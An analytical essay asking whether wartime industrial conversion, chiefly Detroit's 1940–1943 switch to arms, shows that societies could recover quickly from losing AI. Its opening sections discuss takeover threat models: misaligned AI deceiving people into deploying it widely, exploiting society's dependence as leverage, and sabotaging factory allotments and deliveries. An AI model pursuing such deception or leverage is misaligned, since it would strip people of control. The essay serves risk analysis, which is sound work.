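# Wartime Industrial Mobilization and Rapid Substitution as Evidence That Societies Could Adapt to Losing AI

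## What the argument from past mobilizations claims

Industrial mobilization is the redirection of a country's factories, workers and materials towards goods needed in an emergency. The best-known example is the United States in the Second World War, when car makers switched from making cars to making arms. The Covid-19 pandemic brought smaller examples. Manufacturers built ventilators within weeks in 2020, and vaccines arrived within a year. The argument from past mobilizations is that societies could adapt to losing AI, because these episodes suggest that a society under pressure can replace or multiply something vital much faster than in ordinary times.

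The dispute concerns *AI dependence*, in which AI systems do essential work that people could not quickly do without them. Suppose that hospitals, ports, power companies and armies come to depend on AI in this way, and that the systems then fail or turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. One side holds that dependence would give misaligned systems leverage over people, since an AI that already runs a port does not have to capture it. This leverage would lower the *takeover threshold*, the level of capability a misaligned AI would need to seize control from humans. The other side replies that societies replace what they lose. It cites past mobilizations as evidence that societies have a large *adaptive capacity*, the ability to reorganize after a shock so that they still meet essential needs.

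### Why dependence might lower the threshold

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) described a world in which AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring, since events move too fast for people to follow. He thought that if all of these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. But if every system trained with deep learning had turned hostile at once in early 2023, he thought people would "probably be OK", though he added that this was not totally obvious. The two answers differ partly because the future systems would be more capable and partly because people would have handed over more work to them.

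A member of Christiano's audience objected that people already depend on technology this way, because a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid went out. Christiano found that plausible and said much the same of cars. But a misaligned AI, unlike a power grid, could exploit people's dependence on it.

There is more than one way to reach that position. Richard Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), describe AI systems that deceive people into deploying them widely and then use their positions to disempower humans. Deception may be unnecessary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes people creating a "state of vulnerability" themselves by using advanced AI for high-stakes work on mistaken assumptions, accepting more risk to get more use out of it, or hurrying to keep up with competitors. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all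 of us combined* argues that even "merely human-level" AI could win by quickly coming to rival human civilization in numbers and resources.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process without a seizure of power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and people may lose their say over the future through small steps that each looked reasonable. The paper contrasts this with the abrupt takeover that AI safety researchers usually discuss, and it does not argue that the gradual process would make an abrupt takeover easier. Others could argue that it would, because a society that has drifted into this state has fewer people able to resist AI or do without it.

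Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the idea of leverage a mathematical form. Each side's leverage rests on what the other would lose if cooperation stopped. Let b stand for how well off humans were before AI, and δ for the fraction of b that they would lose in a breakdown. Their fallback d is then

d = (1 − δ) × b

If δ is 0, a breakdown returns people to life as it was before AI, and if δ is 0.5, it leaves them half as well off as that. Mohseni proves that, whenever the two sides reach an agreement, a higher δ never raises the human share of resources and never lowers the degree of alignment needed to keep people better off than before AI. If the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power, people end up close to d or, if it is higher, at the minimum payment that keeps human labour and institutions useful to the AI.

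Mohseni explicitly assumes in the model that δ grows with AI capability. The losses in the model come from fighting, or from AI outbidding people for land, energy and materials. Lost skills and closed plants would presumably also raise δ, since they would keep a society from simply returning to its old methods. The model also has no term for recovery, so δ stays constant throughout any one breakdown. The argument from past mobilizations is that recovery would be quick, so δ would fall fast even if it started high.

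### The reply, in premises

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Parts of it are scattered across sources, most of which answer a slightly different question. In the comments under his own sceptical article on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked what a hostile AI could do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He pointed out that a large factory needs permits and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would figure out that they were building killer robots, and some would report it. A remote island would first need ports and airports. He argued that any such project would "get noticed and stopped". Another commenter expected people to drop their quarrels as soon as anyone suspected the threat.

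These are doubts about an AI that starts with no hold on the physical world. One reply in the same thread grants that "if we put AI in charge of everything then we're in trouble", and recommends keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Someone who thinks that people will put AI in charge anyway, and still expects them to come through, needs a further argument. It would run like this:

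1. Societies have substituted quickly under pressure. (*Substitution* means meeting a need with a different input, product or method when the usual one is missing or insufficient.)
2. The preconditions of those successes would survive AI dependence. (A *precondition* is something that had to be in place before the emergency for fast substitution to work.)
3. A society could bear the loss of AI until substitutes arrived.
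4. So the leverage that AI gained from dependence would be temporary, and dependence would not make a takeover much easier.

The first premise is historical and, in some form, plainly true. Most of the disagreement is about the second. Rapid substitution probably requires intact skills, working coordination, existing designs, months in which to act, and *slack*, which is unused labour, plant or materials that a government can put to work without taking them from another essential use. AI dependence could erode several of these. Kulveit and colleagues write of "anticipatory disinvestment" in human skills, where people stop paying to train workers because they expect machines to do the job. The essay *Keep The Future Human* warns of "near total intellectual dependence", with human understanding of key systems wasting away. Both are predictions, but researchers can measure whether skills decay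 in this way and how fast.

The third premise is about time. Adapting in time means surviving the worst stretch, which depends on which services fail first and how long stocks last. Averages can mislead because they hide that stretch. If losing AI halved living standards for one year out of twenty, the average loss over the whole period would be only 2.5 per cent, but people in a city with no clean water for a month would still have to survive that month.

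Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is less comforting than it seems. A threat can work before anyone carries it out, so a government that fully expects to recover in two years may still give in to avoid the first month of disruption. An AI with a temporary advantage could also use it to make the advantage permanent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano named two separate problems for people who want to take power back from a collective system much stronger than they are: they have no other options, and the system could stop them. Past mobilizations are relevant to the first problem but much less so to the second, because the enemy in 1942 was overseas and did not run the factories in Detroit.

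Wartime conversion may also show how quickly AI could replace human workers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used it to show how fast superintelligent AI could build itself a workforce. He described car factories switching to robots, which have similar components, and a robot economy following within months. If conversion is that fast, AI could stop needing people while they were still working to replace it. Anyone who expects people to replace AI quickly has to explain why AI would not benefit from the same speed. Lee's points about permits and suspicious workers are one possible answer, but it gets weaker the more of the permitting and the work AI already does.

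### Four different tasks

The word "substitution" covers at least four kinds of work, and evidence about one does not carry over neatly to another.

Industrial conversion means switching existing civilian plants, tools and workers to a different product, as the American car industry did. The skills and much of the equipment are already there, and the hard part is rearranging them. Inventing a product, as the vaccine developers had to do, is limited by scientific knowledge and the time that testing takes. Multiplying an existing product means making far more of something that a few firms already know how to make. Much of the ventilator effort did this, though some teams drew up new designs. The remaining task is replacing a lost input, when something that factories or households use every day stops arriving and they have to carry on with less of it or use something else.

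Losing AI would mean losing an input, whereas the three famous cases were mostly conversion, invention and multiplication. A government that wants more aircraft or a new vaccine can draw on the rest of the economy, which is still working, but the loss of an input can damage the effort to replace it. The damage would be unusually severe with AI, because a dependent society would be using AI to plan production, route deliveries and write the software that its emergency agencies run on.

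The resources an abandoned method depends on also tend to disappear, which makes going back harder. Mohseni mentions, while making a different point, that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A farmer who lost his tractor in the 1970s could not have gone back to the methods of 1910 that season, because the animals he needed did not exist and breeding them takes years.

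What would replace the AI also matters. People could take the work back, organizations could revive older software, or a government could drop less urgent services and concentrate its experts on the rest. The quickest fix would often be another company's AI system. That works well if only one product is faulty, but it fails if many systems go wrong together, and Christiano spent part of his talk on reasons why failures might be correlated across systems.

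### Which cases people remember

Famous mobilizations are a poor sample of emergencies because people retell successes more often than failures. Suppose 100 societies try to replace something vital in a hurry and 30 succeed. If writers retell 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, readers see 27 successes and 7 failures. They conclude that such efforts work about 79 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

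The bias also runs in the other direction. Famines and collapses are memorable too, and historians rarely write about shortages that a purchasing department fixed in a week. So the true success rate could be higher than it appears from the famous cases, at least for small losses. The rate is unknown and cannot be estimated from those cases.

People also remember the successful mobilizations as smoother than they were. William Janeway, whose father wrote an early history of the American war economy, complained in Project Syndicate in April 2020 that the comparison between the war and the pandemic misled people. Before the wartime system worked, he wrote, one new agency after another failed to set priorities among the goods competing for the country's capacity. He thought the pandemic was an easier production problem, because the list of urgent goods was short and their order obvious, yet the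 American government still botched it. Janeway was not writing about AI, but a society that lost AI would more likely face the problem of the 1940s, with hospitals, banks, ports and utilities all competing for the same few engineers.

The form of selection that most weakens the argument concerns the second premise. Governments tried conversion where the preconditions were already present. They asked car makers for tanks because car makers had machine shops and people who could run them. Such cases can prove that fast substitution is possible, which refutes the claim that modern economies are too rigid to change course, but they cannot show what happens when the preconditions are missing. Evidence about that has to come from places where the skills or the suppliers had already gone.

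### What different kinds of evidence can show

No society has yet depended on AI in the sense defined above and then lost it, so all of the evidence is indirect.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative records of the car industry's conversion | Which plants changed over, under what orders, and how long each step took | Whether the same orders would have worked without the engineers and tools already there |
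| Production statistics | How far output rose, and how much labour and capital went in | Why it rose, or what civilians gave up, unless someone counted that as well |
| Histories of lost inputs such as rubber and ball bearings | How people cope when something they need stops arriving | The loss of an input that nearly every other activity uses |
| Audits of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme | What public money and coordination sped up, and where delays arose | How long the work would have taken from a standing start in the science |
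| Engineering reports on ventilators | Design choices, dates and setbacks, in detail | How typical the team was, since teams that give up seldom publish |
| Slow restarts of lapsed production | What missing skills and suppliers cost in years and money | How much faster people would have moved in an emergency |
| Experiments and field studies on skills | Whether individuals get worse at work they hand to AI | What happens to a whole profession over a generation |
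| Outages | How organizations behave in the first hours or days without a system | A loss that lasts for months, or one that an adversary prolongs |
| Scenarios | What follows from stated assumptions about a takeover or a collapse | Whether the assumptions are right |

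## Administrative records: how the American car industry converted, 1940–1943

When war broke out in Europe in 1939, no American car company was making military equipment, and in 1940 the companies sold about 3.7 million vehicles. By the summer of 1942, nearly all of their work was for the war. The federal agencies that ran the changeover kept detailed files, which officials used during the 1940s to write long internal histories. Later writers have built on those histories, including Wanek (2026) in *Arsenal in Transition*. Wanek, a US Army strategist, favours a modern conversion programme, though much of his account describes how badly the original one went at first.

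### From voluntary contracts to a ban on cars

In the 1930s the War Department planned for civilian factories to make 90 per cent of its munitions in a war, but it had little money to rehearse this. In 1938 Congress let the army and navy place *educational orders*. Under these contracts a company studied a weapon, suggested changes that would make it easier to mass-produce, and tried out its manufacturing methods. Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. But the army placed only two such orders for tanks, and neither was of much use. Between 1920 and 1935 it had built 35 tanks, using hand tools and a different design each time.

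Mobilization sped up in May 1940, when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. President Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission from the First World War and made William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, its adviser on industrial production. The commission could not order companies to take war work, and the car companies had reasons to hold back. Their sales were recovering from the Depression, and a weapons contract meant buying machinery and training workers for a business that might vanish when peace came. In 1940 only 8 per cent of the industry's workers were on defence production.

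Knudsen negotiated the first cut in car production in April 1941, when he was running a successor agency, the Office of Production Management (OPM). The companies agreed to a cut of roughly 20 per cent for six months from August. The final terms were 21.5 per cent for General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, 15 per cent for medium-sized firms and no cut for small ones. Since the baseline was a year of record output, the cut did little harm to sales.

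Another new agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, thought this far too gentle. It announced a compulsory cut of 50 per cent without consulting OPM. In *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the military historian Gropman (1996) recounts that the quarrel went to Roosevelt, who gave OPM control of civilian supply. Knudsen then announced a compulsory cut of 43 per cent for the year from August 1941, although one of the internal histories puts it at 50. OPM was cautious partly out of deference to industry, but its officials also feared mass layoffs if car production fell before there was enough arms work to replace it.

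The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the bargaining. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. At its first meeting the board ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas, and the last car came off the line on 10 February. Defence work in the industry grew by 46 per cent in the two months after the ban. By July 1942 an estimated 95.1 per cent of the industry was doing defence work.

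That last figure shows what the industry was working on, not how much it produced, and it was bound to be high once making civilian cars was illegal. Output did eventually become very large. Gropman credits the car companies with 455,522 of the 812,615 aircraft engines the country made during the war, along with about 27,000 complete aircraft.

### Plants, machine tools and changing designs

The car industry's "conversion" often meant building new plants rather than refitting old ones. In October 1941 the car companies planned to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new plants that the government paid for, and 38 per cent in converted ones. Jeeps and trucks fitted fairly easily into existing factories, but tanks and aircraft needed larger and stronger buildings with a different layout. Munitions were a more extreme case, needing entirely new factories because so few civilian ones were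 suitable; Wanek cites Tyler Hacker's 2025 study *Arsenal of Democracy: Myth or Model?* on this point. Shipbuilders, by contrast, already had yards designed for naval work, according to Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016), which Wanek also cites.

Engineering does not fully explain the 62 per cent. Early estimates of how much of the industry's plant could be adapted ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, with the car companies' estimates at the bottom of that range. A Senate committee later noted that the companies changed their minds only after the government had made it impossible to build cars. There is no direct evidence that they misled anyone, but a company selling cars at a good profit had an obvious reason to doubt that its factories could make anything else.

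The Defense Plant Corporation, a government lender founded in August 1940, paid for many of the new plants. The government owned them and private companies ran them for a fee, so taxpayers would bear the loss if the war ended early. Of the $1.53 billion the corporation put into plants for the War Department, $767 million went to projects tied to car makers.

Tank production relied heavily on government-owned plants of this type. The army had first gone to locomotive builders, who knew heavy machinery but made only a few engines at a time. Knudsen wanted mass production, so he asked Chrysler to run a new factory, the Detroit Tank Arsenal. Construction ran from September 1940 to April 1941. The arsenal and a second government-owned plant, run by the car-body maker Fisher Body, made 35,371 tanks, or 40 per cent of the American total.

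A new building was useless without *machine tools*, the powered machines, such as lathes and presses, that shape parts for other goods and machines. In 1940 most of them came from about 200 small firms with fewer than 100 employees on average. These firms did not want to expand for a war that might not come. Tools took 6 to 12 months to arrive, and the contracting system made the wait worse because companies usually ordered tools only after signing the main contract for a weapon, when they needed the tools immediately. Some factories also hoarded tools they were not using.

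Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its own engine plant in Chicago, and in late 1943, around the peak of war production, it still had only three-quarters of them. The Defense Plant Corporation dealt with such shortages by buying tools before anyone had asked for them and keeping a pool for whichever contractor needed them next. It placed its first large order, for $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.361 billion in 1942.

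By then officials were also looking for tools that civilian factories already had. The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942) is the transcript of a board conference for trade-press editors on 13 February 1942, three days after the last civilian car was built. Philip Reed, who ran the board's industry branches, told the editors that the country would have to manage with "practically no additional machine tools of critical categories", because earlier orders had taken them all. His staff were searching the typewriter, laundry-machine, paper-machine and other industries to match up usable sets of equipment.

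The officials told the editors stories of ingenuity. Eight makers of gas stoves had pooled their plants to build aircraft rudders. A maker of handbag frames wanted to produce a loading device for a rapid-fire gun, but the drawings called for a casting, and he had neither the milling machine nor the grinder to finish one. He redesigned the part in pressed steel, which his own machines could handle, and halved its weight. The officials chose these stories to inspire other manufacturers, so the cases are a poor guide to how the average firm fared. They do illustrate the value of *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people hold through practice and that manuals and drawings do not fully record. The frame maker could redesign the part because he knew what his presses could do, which no one in Washington knew.

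Workers had to learn new methods too, though most were building on a trade they already knew. Skilled welders from car-body plants needed three to six weeks to qualify on stainless steel. The companies that had taken war contracts first did much of the teaching. Their engineers had to show newcomers how to make the same guns, and some complained that they could not both train other contractors and produce. Reed also favoured letting a firm keep making some civilian goods while it retooled so that its trained workforce stayed together, which he evidently thought was worth a little wasted metal.

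Designs kept changing. At its Willow Run plant in Michigan, Ford was trying to build the B-24 bomber the way it built cars, a method that works best when every unit is the same. Engineers made 372 modifications to the initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Changes to the nose turret in 1943 took another 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 hours of retooling. Together, the two rounds of changes took about 600,000 hours, a year's work for 300 people. Ford responded by building aircraft in blocks. It made a set number to the existing design while preparing the line for the next version, and accepted that some bombers would be out of date when they left the factory.

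### Why coordination took so long

None of the early agencies had the authority to settle who should get what. The National Defense Advisory Commission had seven advisers, each reporting separately to Roosevelt, and no chairman. Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the commission which types to build. OPM had two heads, Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman, and no control over what the army and navy ordered. In August 1941 Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board under Nelson, who was Knudsen's subordinate at OPM but now outranked him on priorities. The journalist Bruce Catton, a harsh critic who was there, described Knudsen, a month after Pearl Harbor, asking car executives which of them could make machine guns.

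The War Production Board had much stronger powers. It could compel any producer to accept a war order and could requisition property. But Nelson left buying to the army and navy, which wanted more than the economy could make. Their requests for 1943 came to $110 billion, and it took several rounds of cuts to bring them down to about $80 billion, which officials thought possible. The War Department also switched locomotive plants to making tanks and then found that it needed locomotives. Roosevelt did not create a referee whose decisions he was willing to back until May 1943, when he set up the Office of War Mobilization.

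Historians disagree about who was to blame. Gropman stresses Roosevelt's habit of setting up rival agencies and supporting none of them. The economic historian Paul Koistinen, whom Gropman discusses at length, argues that big business set the terms. He says the executives who came to Washington for a dollar a year protected their own firms, and that Roosevelt picked Nelson because Nelson was unlikely to be a strong leader. Robert Cuff replied that Roosevelt had very little political room in the late 1930s. Gropman accepts that the largest firms took most of the contracts, but asks where else the government could have turned in an emergency. The country had the factories and engineers throughout, and all of these accounts trace the trouble to politics.

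The clearest failure was the system of *priority ratings*, government orders that a supplier fill certain contracts before others. Officials first rated urgent contracts A-1. So many contracts got that rating that officials added a higher grade, A-1-a, which soon had too many contracts as well. They then divided the top grade into ten steps, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added an AA band above it, but the system still broke down. A rating could move a contract up the queue but couldn't shorten the queue, so every procurement officer had good reason to insist on the top grade.

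The armed services often did not know what they needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper for the first two years of war, but the real figure was close to a million tons.

The War Production Board eventually replaced the queue with a budget. Its Controlled Materials Plan worked in quarterly rounds:

1. Each subcontractor drew up a bill of materials, a list of how much steel, copper and aluminium went into one unit of its product.
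2. The prime contractor, which held the main contract, added its own needs and sent the total to the agency that was buying the goods.
3. The agency added up all its programmes and submitted a request to the board.
4. The board compared the requests with the metal it expected to be available that quarter and gave each agency a fixed amount.
5. The agency divided its amount among its prime contractors, which kept what they needed to buy metal themselves and passed the rest down to their suppliers.

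Suppose the mills can make 100 tons of a metal in a quarter and the army and navy each want 80. With ratings, both services mark all 160 tons as urgent. The mills sell 100 tons to whoever reaches them first, and some factories get only half the metal they need to finish anything. With allotments, each service might get 50 tons and have to decide which of its own programmes to shrink. Under the plan, the people who knew the programmes made the cuts before the metal left the mill.

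The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen agencies with a claim on these metals, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply. It dates the plan's partial operation from 1 April 1943 and its full operation from 1 July, so the mobilization's best piece of coordination arrived a year after the car industry had converted. An earlier scheme in 1942, which required every manufacturer to apply directly to the board, had proved too cumbersome. Bad coordination did not prevent conversion, but it delayed production. In November 1942 more than 10,000 tanks were behind schedule because there was not enough steel for their tracks.

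This history offers some support for the view that a society would cope without AI. Officials designed the plan in the middle of a war and ran it on paper forms. But it took many thousands of staff, and it relied on every subcontractor knowing what went into its own product. A company whose AI system had chosen the materials, placed the orders and kept the records might struggle to fill in the first form.

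### How long it took

War production peaked in November 1943, according to the economic historian Field (2025) in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. The time it took to reach that peak depends on which starting date is used.

| Starting point | What happened then | Months until 95.1 per cent of the car industry was on defence work (July 1942) | Months until the production peak (November 1943) |
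|---|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | Germany attacked in the west and Roosevelt revived the advisory commission | 26 | 42 |
| December 1941 | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor | 7 | 23 |
| February 1942 | The last civilian car left the line | 5 | 21 |

The claim that Detroit converted in a few months matches the bottom row of the table's middle column. That entry fairly describes how quickly the companies switched their efforts once they had no choice, but readers can learn little from it about how long the country waited for weapons.

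The peak is also an imperfect endpoint for measuring the conversion, because a society in trouble needs enough of something, not the most it could make. American factories built 331 tanks in 1940, about 4,050 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. By 1943 they could have made 7,705 a month, but monthly output never went much above 4,000 because the army did not want more, and four of the sixteen tank plants closed before the end of the year. Tank production was therefore sufficient well before November 1943.

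It is harder to say whether the nineteen months between May 1940 and Pearl Harbor mattered. Field calculates that barely 5 per cent of real American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. Only one in twelve of the war's roughly 300,000 aircraft had been built by then. Most of the government-owned plant was also added later. By his figures, it increased the country's manufacturing capital by about 8 per cent in 1941, 27 per cent in 1942 and 41 per cent in 1943. He uses the spending figures to argue that 1941 was still a peacetime year economically. If he is right, almost the whole build-up happened in under two years, which seems to support the view that societies can adapt quickly.

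Gropman disagrees, and thinks that by the end of 1941 foreign orders, new plants and early contracts had laid the foundation for the later surge. The United States first spent its money on building factories, while Germany made more weapons in the factories it already had. Spending shares don't show the effect of this choice, because a dollar spent on a tank plant in 1941 counts the same as a dollar spent on shells in 1944, even though a plant has to be built before it can produce anything.

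Field's observation that the government rationed almost nothing except machine tools before Pearl Harbor supports this case. The early programme, though small, had already used up the supply of the equipment that took longest to get. A company that first ordered tools in December 1941 would have received them between June and December 1942, even with no other orders ahead of it. The Detroit Tank Arsenal, which took seven months to build, had been open since April 1941. Without the earlier orders, output in 1942 would have been far lower and the peak would probably have slipped into 1944.

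The peak would probably have slipped by less than nineteen months, because the country used that time badly. Nelson told the editors at the War Production Board conference that industry and government had "wasted the golden months" in which they could have expanded steel, copper and chemicals. Still, the early effort, though small, went into the slowest part of the job. Without that early work, a country with the same factories and the same urgency would probably have needed between 23 and 42 months to reach the same peak, and closer to 23 if it avoided the arguments.

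The United States could wait two years for a substitute partly because Britain and the Soviet Union were already fighting, and partly because ordinary American life continued in the meantime. A society that had lost AI from its hospitals and ports would have much less time.

### What had to be there already

Some of what made the conversion work existed in 1940, but the rest took time to develop. The country began with almost no coordination and improvised it over three years, so an otherwise healthy society could build working coordination under pressure and didn't need much of it beforehand. Good tank designs were also missing at the start. Chrysler had barely begun making the M3 tank when the army declared it obsolete and ordered the M4.

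Knudsen went to the car companies mainly because they already had engineers. These firms brought out new models every year, so their staff were used to redesigning tools and rearranging production lines at short notice. They built their first tanks largely by hand in the tool rooms while the rest of the plant was still changing over. These engineers had learned the work by making cars, and nobody could have trained others like them in the time available. A society that had left its engineering to AI for a decade would have fewer such people.

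The country could also free a large supply of resources by stopping car production. Car making took 18 per cent of the nation's steel in 1939, and Gropman puts the industry's share of rubber at 80 per cent, lead at 34 per cent and copper at 13 per cent. In 1942 the army needed trucks more than civilians needed new cars, and the ban released the kinds of metal, machines and skilled workers that arms makers were short of. Millions of unemployed people were also available. After losing AI, a government would have to look for an equally dispensable activity whose staff could do the work that AI had been doing. Closing restaurants, for example, would free many workers, but few would have the skills to run a power grid.

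Finally, the factories were out of the enemy's reach. Gropman ranks the two oceans above raw materials, transport and skilled labour among the American advantages, because they kept bombers away. But Britain and the Soviet Union lost plants to German attack and still produced large quantities of arms, which is evidence that a determined society can mobilize under fire. Germany, however, could only bomb or capture factories, whereas a hostile AI that managed allotments and deliveries could change a factory's allotment of copper or send its machine tools to the wrong city.

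## Production statistics: how much output grew and at what cost

When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018) reports that American factories finished 6,086 aircraft that year, 19,433 in 1941 and 96,318 in 1944. It also reports that eighteen shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, between 1941 and 1945.

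The growth was very uneven. Transport equipment other than cars, such as ships and aircraft, made up 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 per cent in 1944 and 2.7 per cent in 1948. In 1944 roughly 40 per cent of manufacturing went into munitions.

The argument about AI depends partly on where the extra output came from. Another society might also find better methods if those were the main source, but it could not copy growth that came mainly from idle workers and factories unless it had them too.

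### Where the extra labour and plant came from

Unemployment fell from 10.9 per cent in May 1940 to 1.5 per cent in August 1945, according to *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025). But most of the unemployed found work before most of the munitions were produced. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, describes the economy as close to full employment by late 1941, though economists dispute the exact rate. Field estimates that about 95 per cent of real defence spending was still to come. The recovery of 1940 and 1941 had presumably put many people to work on civilian goods the country could do without, and the government could later tell their employers to stop, freeing the workers for war production.

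The armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to over 12 million in 1945, so employers hired more women, teenagers and older workers. Field doubts that this made the workforce much less skilled. Employers valued women's dexterity in assembling small parts, and men's experience mattered less once the products changed.

Factories also worked people longer and used their buildings more fully. The average week in manufacturing was 40.6 hours in 1941, but production workers in the median aircraft plant averaged nearly 50 hours in 1942 and about 45 after that. Ilzetzki measured how fully a plant used its buildings and machines by comparing its actual hours with the total if it ran its busiest shift around the clock. The median aircraft plant reached 52 per cent at the end of 1942, against about 35 per cent in peacetime, which meant about 50 per cent more production time from the same buildings.

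The aircraft industry's records allow a rough estimate of how much growth in output came from added inputs and how much from better use of them. After January 1942, hours worked and floor space each grew to about 2.5 times their starting level, while the number of aircraft produced grew to 3.5 times, so each unit of input yielded about 40 per cent more aircraft. Extra labour and space therefore explain roughly 70 per cent of the growth in logarithmic terms. Measuring output by weight to allow for the larger aircraft of later years, Ilzetzki puts the productivity gain at roughly 250 per cent, which would leave inputs explaining no more than half of the growth.

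Besides cars, manufacturers stopped making refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, which freed more labour and metal. Nobody could make televisions between April 1942 and August 1945. Even so, Rockoff finds that real consumer spending fell only between 1941 and 1942 and stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war. He warns that price controls and missing goods make such figures hard to trust, but histories of the home front also describe people spending freely on films, magazines and nightclubs.

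Americans had stopped buying new durable goods but kept using their old ones. A family whose refrigerator worked in 1942 could usually wait three years for a better one. An AI service is different because people cannot keep using it once it stops running.

### Learning curves

Many economists have explained the falling cost of wartime goods by learning on the job. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production, proposed what economists now call a *learning curve*, the fall in labour or cost per unit as the total number of units made rises. In its usual form,

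h(N) = h(1) × N^(−k)

where h(N) is the number of hours the Nth unit takes and k sets the steepness of the curve. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts hours per unit by 20 per cent, then 2^(−k) = 0.8 and k is about 0.32. For a product whose first unit takes 100,000 hours, the formula gives:

| Units made so far | Hours for the latest unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 |
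| 8 | 51,200 |
| 64 | 26,214 |
| 1,024 | 10,737 |

Making the second unit takes 20,000 fewer hours than making the first. After the 1,024th, manufacturers must make another 1,024 units to cut the hours by a further 20 per cent, which saves only about 2,100 hours per unit. Hours per unit therefore fall furthest in long runs of one product, which the war provided. Manufacturers built 18,482 B-24 bombers but only 742 post-war B-52s. A society replacing AI in thousands of different jobs would probably have to start many separate learning curves from the beginning.

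Governments give more orders to factories that are already efficient, which weakens the evidence for such curves. Ilzetzki found that aircraft production lines with more accumulated output had been more productive throughout the previous year, so part of the apparent effect of experience existed before the lines gained that experience. Methods can also improve everywhere over time, and because a factory's total output rises over the same period, this general improvement can be mistaken for an effect of the factory's own experience.

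Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the war to separate the effects of experience and time on production costs. Battlefield needs drove demand, and production of many weapons rose and then fell, so experience and time were less closely correlated than usual. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet hours per car kept falling. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 military products, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a general time trend. The effect of experience varied greatly between products.

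The Liberty ships are the most famous case. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by workers and shipyards. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) collected data from the National Archives on investment and ship quality. If a yard installs better equipment as it builds more ships, hours per ship will fall even if nobody learns. Including the capital data considerably changed Thompson's estimates of learning. Lafond and colleagues read his results as showing that labour productivity rose mostly because of added capital.

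Some of the remaining gain came from lower quality. Shipbuilders saved labour by welding hulls instead of riveting them, and Field reports that more than 100 Liberty ships sank within ten years of launch because poor welds led to fractures. That would be about one ship in 27. A government losing cargo ships to submarines might reasonably accept that risk, but an economist who treats all the ships as equal in quality will mistake some of the labour saved by lowering quality for learning.

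Researchers also disagree about how long the learning lasted. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the yards lost much less of it than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly none. A study of Lockheed airliners estimated a loss of 5 per cent of accumulated experience a month, which would remove about 46 per cent in a year.

### Field's estimates for manufacturing

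Even a large and genuine fall in the cost of ships and aircraft would not show that industry as a whole became more efficient. Field tested that by estimating *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. He used a standard formula:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

The weights reflect the approximate shares of income that go to capital and labour. Field measured output as manufacturers' value added, adjusted for inflation using consumer prices for durable and non-durable goods. He measured labour by combining the number of full-time workers with weekly hours, and capital by adding government-owned plants to privately owned ones.

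Between 1941 and 1948, output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, labour by 1.94 per cent and capital by 6.75 per cent. The formula gives

1.98 − (0.3 × 6.75) − (0.7 × 1.94) = −1.40 per cent a year.

Manufacturing productivity fell by about 9 per cent over the seven years, whereas it had risen by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

Counting government-owned plants makes the estimated fall in total factor productivity much larger. With private capital alone, which grew by 3.90 per cent a year, Field's 2018 estimate was a fall of only 0.55 per cent a year. Critics could object to including those plants because an aircraft factory standing empty in 1948 was not an input to production. Output per hour, which does not depend on how capital is counted, grew by just 0.04 per cent a year over the period.

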